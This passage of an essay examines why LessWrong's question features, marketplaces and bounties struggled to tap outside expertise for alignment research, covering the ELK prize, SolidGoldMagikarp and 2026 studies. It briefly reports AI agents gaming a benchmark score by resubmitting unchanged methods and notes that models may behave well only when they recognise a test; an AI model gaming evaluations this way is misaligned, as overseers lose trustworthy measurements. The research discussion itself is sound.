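Finally, the site needed askers and answerers to arrive together. Researchers wouldn't write up hard questions without some hope of an answer, and capable people wouldn't regularly visit a page full of questions about pronunciation and freeze-dried mussel powder, to use Ruby's examples. LessWrong at least started with an audience. *Arbital postmortem*, a retrospective on an earlier site for explaining difficult ideas, describes a question-and-answer system that received almost no questions because nobody used the platform.

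The LessWrong team tried to address the problem of dividing up questions. In May 2019, Achmiz asked in *What is this new (?) Less Wrong feature?* about an unfamiliar box on his editing page. Raemon, a team member, explained that it had leaked from a feature for related questions, which let a user create twenty sub-questions without flooding the front page. The team had released the feature without an announcement, and most of its users so far were team members trying it on complex questions, such as what people could definitely do about colonising space.

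Hiding the sub-questions made sense for regular readers, but it worked against the purpose of splitting a problem. A passing specialist might be able to answer a narrow sub-question, but would never see it if they looked only at the front page. Raemon planned to make a sub-question visible again if it got enough votes, though few people would see it to vote for it while it was hidden.

### A marketplace or a prize

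Ruby's alternative was his marketplace for intellectual labour, like TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. People looking for work would publish profiles with their qualifications and past answers. Researchers could advertise a task and take offers, or browse the profiles and approach someone privately. The researcher and worker would agree a price beforehand, so the worker would be sure of payment, and they could talk as often as they liked.

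This answers several of his objections. It also allows for private research and dull jobs such as formatting a paper. LessWrong could collect a few dozen profiles before approaching well-known researchers, so the two sides wouldn't have to join at the same time. But Ruby saw that if research is hard to divide, hiring help doesn't make it easier to divide, and vetting candidates might take more effort than the work was worth. The marketplace also relies on the hirer recognising the right person from a profile, and Brown's day job would not have suggested that he was the right person for a solar-powered router.

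One commenter preferred bounties, paid for the best answer after people had submitted their work. With a bounty, he wouldn't need to find a competent person, supervise them or define "finished" in advance. Competition among the answerers would solve the problem of trust, and if nobody produced anything good, he would learn that the question was harder than he thought. Raemon agreed, but leaned towards dividing a fixed sum among everyone who had helped, because part of the work is reshaping the question.

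Bounties move the risk from the asker to the answerers, who want compensation for it. In a parallel discussion, one user guessed that he would have a 20% chance of winning any given bounty, so he wanted five times his normal price. For a question that took a day, that meant about $1,800, compared with about $360 if he were sure of getting paid. Someone proposed letting answerers reserve a question by staking their own money, perhaps 20% of the bounty, but then realized that an asker could reject a good answer, copy it and keep the stake.

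Other users disliked the idea of money altogether. One said it would put him off the site, and that finding someone with the right skills was a bigger obstacle than motivating them. His view is closer to Nielsen's than the team's was. Some evidence for it comes from a user who had won several prizes and treated them more as signals of where to look than as pay. He said he had entered one small contest to show off his research skills and learn something, and two larger ones on alignment to join an ongoing conversation and draw attention to ideas he mostly had already.

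### What the site kept

In June 2019, Ruby still listed the questions platform and the marketplace among the things LessWrong might build, along with a training scheme to supply people who could answer questions. But *Why we spent Q3 optimizing for karma* explains that from July to September the team's only goal was to increase a metric based on karma. The formula raised each post's score to the power of 1.2, so one post with 100 karma counted for about 30% more than four posts with 25 each. A sub-question that interests six people adds almost nothing to this metric. Ruby said that without this goal he would probably have spent more of those months on the questions platform. A quarter of the growth came from short, informal posts, which take less effort to write.

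He later wrote in a comment on *Open problems create paradigms* that the feature had "failed" by the standard of the team's highest hopes. Full-time researchers at places such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, weren't handing parts of their work to willing strangers. He now thought a major reason was the difficulty of conveying context. Nielsen's example doesn't include this overhead, and bounties don't remove it. If a researcher needs a week to explain why a question matters and what would count as an answer, they may as well spend that week working on the question themselves.

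Ruby also sketched a replacement called Research Agendas. In May 2021 weathersystems, a newcomer who had come to LessWrong looking for open research and was building a wiki for questions, wrote that it sounded quite useful. Neither Research Agendas nor the marketplace appears to have become a working part of the site. People can still ask questions on LessWrong, and a few use ordinary posts for what Ruby wanted the marketplace to do. In October 2024 one user advertised for an alignment tutor at $100 to $150 an hour and got three comments.

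Bounties survived in a modest form, as a tag on LessWrong. According to the site's *Bounties active*, people have paid them for useful information, new research and changing somebody's mind. *Consider paying for literature or book reviews* reports that LessWrong's 2021 pilot offered $500 per book review and drew 36 submissions, but it also says the bounty tag "isn't used much". It suggests that a small group of funders who each post many bounties could earn a reputation for paying fairly, which would reassure writers who fear a fussy judge. Book reviews suit bounties well because writers need no briefing and most readers can tell whether a review is good.

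### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, offered prizes for work on a much harder problem, called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief steals the diamond and fools the camera. The system may know that the diamond is gone even though the picture still looks fine. The problem is how to train the system to report what it knows, rather than what a person looking at the picture would believe.

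The contest met many of Ruby's conditions. The center had already published a long report that supplied the context, with examples of failed proposals and the reason each one failed. It promised between $5,000 and $50,000 for a good proposal, and its own researchers judged the entries, mostly by looking for a case in which the proposed method would fail. They received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

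So strangers will work on a hard alignment problem if somebody prepares it thoroughly and pays, but the evidence that they brought knowledge the center lacked is weaker. The center said that several entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it, but that most explored approaches it had already considered, and that the entries were more alike than it had expected. This is roughly what the toy model predicts for people who have all read the same report. Matching people to a problem this way was also expensive. The prize money came to about $1,400 per entry, not counting the time judges spent reading all 197 proposals.

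### SolidGoldMagikarp

The case that looks most like Nielsen's programming forums involved no prize. In February 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins published a LessWrong post about strange tokens in OpenAI's language models. Models divide text into chunks called tokens, most of which are common words or parts of words. A few were odd strings, and the models behaved bizarrely when asked to repeat them. ChatGPT, for instance, read "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute".

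Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the strings had been common in the text used to choose the tokens but rare in the text used to train the models, and that the models had therefore learned almost nothing about them. Readers helped trace several of the strings to a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. SolidGoldMagikarp was the username of one of the most prolific counters. The usernames of people who post tens of thousands of such comments appear often in web text, but a company cleaning its training data has good reason to remove comments that contain only a number.

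No directory of alignment experts would list somebody for knowing about competitive counting, and Rumbelow and Watkins could hardly have advertised for it. They showed a large audience a puzzle that needed almost no context, because anyone who recognised a name could say so in a sentence. As with the chess game, though, the answer may have come as much from searching as from prior knowledge. A patient reader could have looked up the usernames without having heard of the forum. The origin of the names was also a small part of the research. Rumbelow and Watkins had already found the tokens and the likely reason for the odd behaviour.

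### Asking a model instead

AI models now offer researchers another source of narrow expertise. If a model helps Alice finish the chemistry in 20 hours, including the time she spends checking it, she writes the paper in 120 hours and keeps all the credit. Her return is 0.83 per 100 hours, against 0.67 with Bob. At that split, she is better off without Bob as long as the chemistry takes her less than 50 hours with the model, which is five times as long as it would take him. She also doesn't have to find the model or negotiate with it, and she can correct a misunderstanding within seconds.

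Trust is the main one of Ruby's obstacles that remains. Alice still has to judge whether the chemistry is right, and she is using the model because she doesn't know chemistry. She also has to realise that her problem involves chemistry, though a model may well be better than a set of tags at helping her see this.

Nobody appears to have counted how often alignment researchers take such questions to a model instead of a forum, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect. Programmers have clearly switched from forums to models. By the end of 2025, their main question site, Stack Overflow, was getting a small fraction of the new questions it got before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though the decline had begun before that release. Programmers can test an answer by running the code, so it is easier for them to rely on a model than it is for alignment researchers.

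Every day, people now post what they believe are major insights on LessWrong, often about AI and often in fields where they had no expertise before a model helped them. The forum's questions feature was meant to encourage people to bring their questions to other users. These posters instead take their questions to a model first and bring the answers to the forum, where readers have to check them.

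Some researchers still preferred to ask people in 2025. LessWrong lists a $500 bounty from April of that year for settling a precise mathematical question in alignment theory, and the offer drew 13 comments. Bounties work best for problems like this one, which are short to state and possible to check. Models have become far better at proofs since then, so a researcher with the same question at the end of 2026 would have good reason to try one before offering a bounty. But nobody else sees a question put to a model in private, so it can't be answered by people the researcher hadn't thought to ask, which is how Rumbelow and Watkins got their answer.

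## When a group fails to use what its members know

Once the right person has read a problem, they still have to mention what they know, and the others have to see that it matters. Nielsen's book has a chapter on how groups fail at this. The chapter uses an experiment that the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published in 1985 as *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*.

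### Three candidates for student president

Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had the best profile, with eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones. B and C each had four good points, eight neutral ones and four bad ones. When every student read the full profiles, 67% preferred A before discussion, and 83% of the groups chose A after it.

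For other groups, the experimenters split the information among the students. Each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of the bad ones. The four students together still had all the information, so they could have rebuilt the full profiles by sharing what they had read. Before the discussion, 25% of the students preferred A and 61% preferred B. Afterwards, 24% of the groups chose A and 71% chose B.

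Nielsen's explanation is that groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows. They also concentrate on what high-status members know and often ignore the rest. Some of this is simple probability. Stasser and Titus later modelled it by giving each member who knows a fact the same chance, *p*, of bringing it up. If *n* members know it, the chance that the group hears it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. The gap can be much wider on a forum. Suppose each reader who knows something relevant has a 5% chance of posting it (the numbers are the writer's own). A point that 40 readers know then has an 87% chance of appearing, while a point that only one reader knows has a 5% chance. Microexpertise is often knowledge that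 only one reader has. Karma may add to the problem, since readers can more easily upvote a point they already recognise.

Unlike four students in a room, forum users have days to reply and can earn some credit for sharing a rare fact. But writing instead of talking doesn't seem to solve the problem. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies of this kind and found that groups shared their members' unique information no better by computer than face to face.

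### Shared praxis, and checking versus finding

Even if the students had pooled everything they knew, they might still have disagreed, because people want different things from a president. They lacked a shared praxis, meaning a common body of knowledge, methods and standards that lets a group agree on what counts as progress. Chess players and mathematicians have one, but Nielsen thinks it can break down even in science, as in the disputes over string theory, which physicists can't yet test.

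Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. A group can use one member's knowledge only if the other members recognise a good contribution when they see it.
2. They can do this reliably only if they have a shared praxis.
3. Even then, the group saves effort only if checking a contribution takes much less work than producing it.
4. Therefore, online collaboration works best in fields with a shared praxis, on problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find.

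Some arithmetic, again the writer's own, shows how demanding these conditions are. Suppose a problem would take 100 hours to solve alone, and one in 20 suggestions from strangers is correct. The person asking will check an average of 20 suggestions to find a correct one, so the forum saves time only if each check takes less than five hours. Unreliable checking does more harm than slow checking. If readers judge each suggestion correctly 80% of the time, only 17% of the suggestions they accept will be correct, compared with 84% if they judge correctly 99% of the time.

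A group without common standards can get round the second premise by deferring to a judge it trusts, as entrants to the 2022 prize for eliciting latent knowledge did, but it can then recognise only what the judge recognises.

### Proofs and experiments

How well alignment research meets these conditions depends on the kind of work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from "crisp", where the criteria are clear and experts reliably agree on the answers, to "fuzzy", where reasonable experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think alignment has more fuzzy tasks than research on making AI more capable. Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, but alignment researchers can't safely release a powerful system to see whether it does something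 terrible. They test stand-ins instead and have to judge what the results imply.

Contributions to a proof are the easiest to judge on their merits, since someone with no reputation can post a missing lemma or a counterexample and any competent reader can check it. But a valid proof doesn't show whether its definitions describe real AI systems. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) classes the question of whether a formal definition captures an intuitive idea as "conceptual", meaning that nobody has access to the true answer or a generally accepted method for finding it, though people can still make progress by debating arguments.

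Experiments with a measured outcome are nearly as easy to check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

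(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

For comparison, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours each devising their own methods. They had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

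The contest favored the agents, who could test a method and improve it, while the researchers couldn't. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of its lead is probably luck.

The result shows almost nothing about whether alignment researchers agree with each other. Nobody asked the 28 to judge one another's ideas, because methods were ranked by benchmark score. People had to agree only on the benchmarks, and researchers could still dispute whether a model that does better on a deception benchmark will be more honest in use. The scores also had to be protected from cheating, which the agents did in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance.

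The study also includes a small test of a forum where the agents normally posted their results and code for the others to read. When the team removed the forum in an experiment on sycophancy, the share of possible improvement that the agents achieved fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance, but Nielsen's argument would predict such a drop for work with a clear score.

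Expert suggestions made no measurable difference in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Specialist knowledge may still be useful, because all the agents had first read a survey of the published research, which presumably included much of what the specialists knew.

### Arguments about future systems

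No benchmark can settle how systems that don't yet exist will behave. The nearest evidence on how much researchers agree on such questions comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which ten safety researchers scored proposals for experiments. Judging a proposal involves guessing which risks will matter and which methods will prove reliable, but this differs from judging an argument about the future.

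A model wrote the 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each one alone, then again after discussing it with a partner. Before the discussion, two researchers who compared the same pair of proposals agreed on the better one 53% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance.

The estimate of 77% applies to a selected set of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They then compared that researcher's choice with the scores of people who hadn't taken part in the discussion. Agreement was 83% in the 50 pairs where one of those people had scored both proposals. So when one experienced researcher sees a clear difference, others usually see it too. For ordinary pairs, 53% is the better guide to how often researchers agree.

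Even 53% may be too low for the field as a whole. The same model wrote all the proposals, and a filter had removed the weaker ones, so the remaining proposals probably differed less than forum posts do. The researchers also had only about six minutes per proposal on the first reading.

The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, plus or minus about ten points. This measures how well the model predicts these researchers' preferences, not how much the researchers agree with each other. Neither the model's accuracy nor the researchers' agreement shows whether those preferences are right.

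The recorded discussions better explain why researchers disagree. In 17% of 129 disagreements, somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know about earlier work. A forum can fix both problems, and someone with microexpertise is well placed to point out the earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. In Nielsen's terms (the comparison is the writer's own), those 44% are gaps in the shared praxis, and one more fact often won't close them. After discussion, agreement rose from 59% to 68% among strongly confident judgements but fell slightly across all judgements, from 53% to 49%.

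Experts may find it easier to agree about a single argument. One argument in Cooper and colleagues' dataset is meant to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the "ought" is already in the statement of her belief. Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because a statement that somebody believes something is purely factual. Another critique is that the premise that all her beliefs are true contains a hidden moral claim, and the raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

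The full dataset behind *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes arguments about risks from AI. The paper estimates from the raters' disagreements that even an ideal judge would score about 85 out of 100 against their ratings, a high ceiling for such a subject. But one researcher rated nearly all the arguments, and the raters followed a detailed rubric, so the figure shows only that a few people can develop a shared way of judging arguments, not that the field has one.

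If other groups can do the same, forum users could find the flaw in an argument about future AI even while they disagree about its conclusion, and somebody with narrow knowledge might find it. How much this helps depends on whether judging arguments well leads people to the right conclusions. Cooper and colleagues assume that it helps, since people generally reach their views on such questions by weighing arguments. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a group can get every piece of evidence right and still combine the pieces badly. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of being misleading. The chance that all five mislead is one in 100,000 if the risks are independent, but it could be as high as one in ten if the studies all rest on the same doubtful assumption.

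### Why unsettled work may need a forum most

Some LessWrong users draw nearly the opposite lesson. Journals publish finished work, so a researcher with a vague but promising idea has few places to take it besides a forum, where several people may object to it within days. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* credits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with quick, detailed, good-faith discussions that traditional venues rarely offer. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he thinks is far too slow for work on the newest models.

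Both views can be right, because Nielsen's conditions predict where online collaboration will succeed most often, while his critics describe where a forum helps most compared with the alternative. For unsettled work, the alternative may be thinking alone, so a forum can be the best place for such work even if the problem rarely gets solved there. People without an agreed framework also tend to invent their own terms, so two of them can work on the same idea without finding each other's posts.

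Forum discussion may also help create a shared praxis where none exists, if enough argument turns a vague worry into something people can test. AI deception was once mostly argued about, but Chen and colleagues could later use existing benchmarks for it. It is hard to say how much of that change the forums caused.

### Knowledge that nobody posts

A forum can't use knowledge that people keep to themselves. *Doing science in the open* (Nielsen, 2009) begins with Robert Hooke, who published his law of springs in 1676 as an anagram so that he could claim priority without helping his rivals. Scientists later began to earn jobs and prestige for what they published, but mainly for papers. When *Nature* let people comment openly on papers under review in 2006, it got few comments, and most had little technical substance. The review site Science Advisor had 1,139 members but only 1,008 reviews. Young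 scientists had little reason to comment, because they had better uses for their time and a critical comment might offend the anonymous referee of their next grant application.

Alignment researchers have more reason to post than outsiders do, because forum contributions carry some weight in their field. The Alignment Forum chooses members by their work, and Daniel Tan, an alignment researcher, lists each post's karma on the personal site where he published *Notes* (2026). Nielsen had similarly recommended measuring new kinds of contribution so that hiring committees could value them, and gave the example of a database that counted citations of physics preprints. But the people most likely to know something the field doesn't are outsiders, such as linguists and statisticians, and forum karma is worth much less to them when their departments have never heard of LessWrong.

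The field's insularity also keeps outsiders away. Transformer describes a small community, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members often work, live and socialise together. According to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, safety researchers outside academia say they don't publish in academic venues partly because everyone they want to talk to already works with them. Researchers who study language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. If so, the newcomers didn't ask the people who already knew those methods. Krueger also wrote that some established academics think LessWrong users are very confident about things they don't understand, which gives those academics little reason to visit.

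Insularity saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, said that strangers need vetting, unlike people he knows. But insularity also makes members' knowledge overlap, which lowered the group's chances in the toy model.

### Research that companies withhold

Outsiders can hardly replace what AI companies' staff know, because only the staff can see in detail how the companies train their strongest models. According to Transformer, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what staff could publish around 2022. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people took on. Transformer also reports that, in a former OpenAI researcher's view, claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its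 downsides.

If this is typical, forum users resemble the students who had all read B's good points and hardly any of the bad ones. The students could have learned the rest by talking to each other, but forum users can't if the people who know the missing facts aren't allowed to post them.

Tan suspects that the companies have an "internal warehouse" of alignment research that they can never publish because it would reveal too much about how they make their models more capable. His only example is an Anthropic post about shaping Claude's motivations, which he found short on detail.

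Companies have good reasons to withhold some findings. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so publishing the method could help competitors, including careless ones. Details of how to defeat a model's safeguards are useful to anyone who wants to misuse the model. Publishing a safety test can ruin it, because later models may learn about the test in training and behave well only when they recognise it. A similar concern may explain why Baig et al. and Cooper et al. provide their datasets only on request.

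A company can instead show sensitive evidence to a few outsiders. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic left some non-public evidence out of its February 2026 risk report but had shared part of that evidence with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Selective sharing gets expert scrutiny without informing competitors, but it reaches only the experts the company already knows to ask. To reach a stranger with the right microexpertise, a company could post a narrow question and keep its reason for asking secret. That might work for a mathematical problem, but for most alignment questions secrecy would make it even harder to give a stranger enough context.
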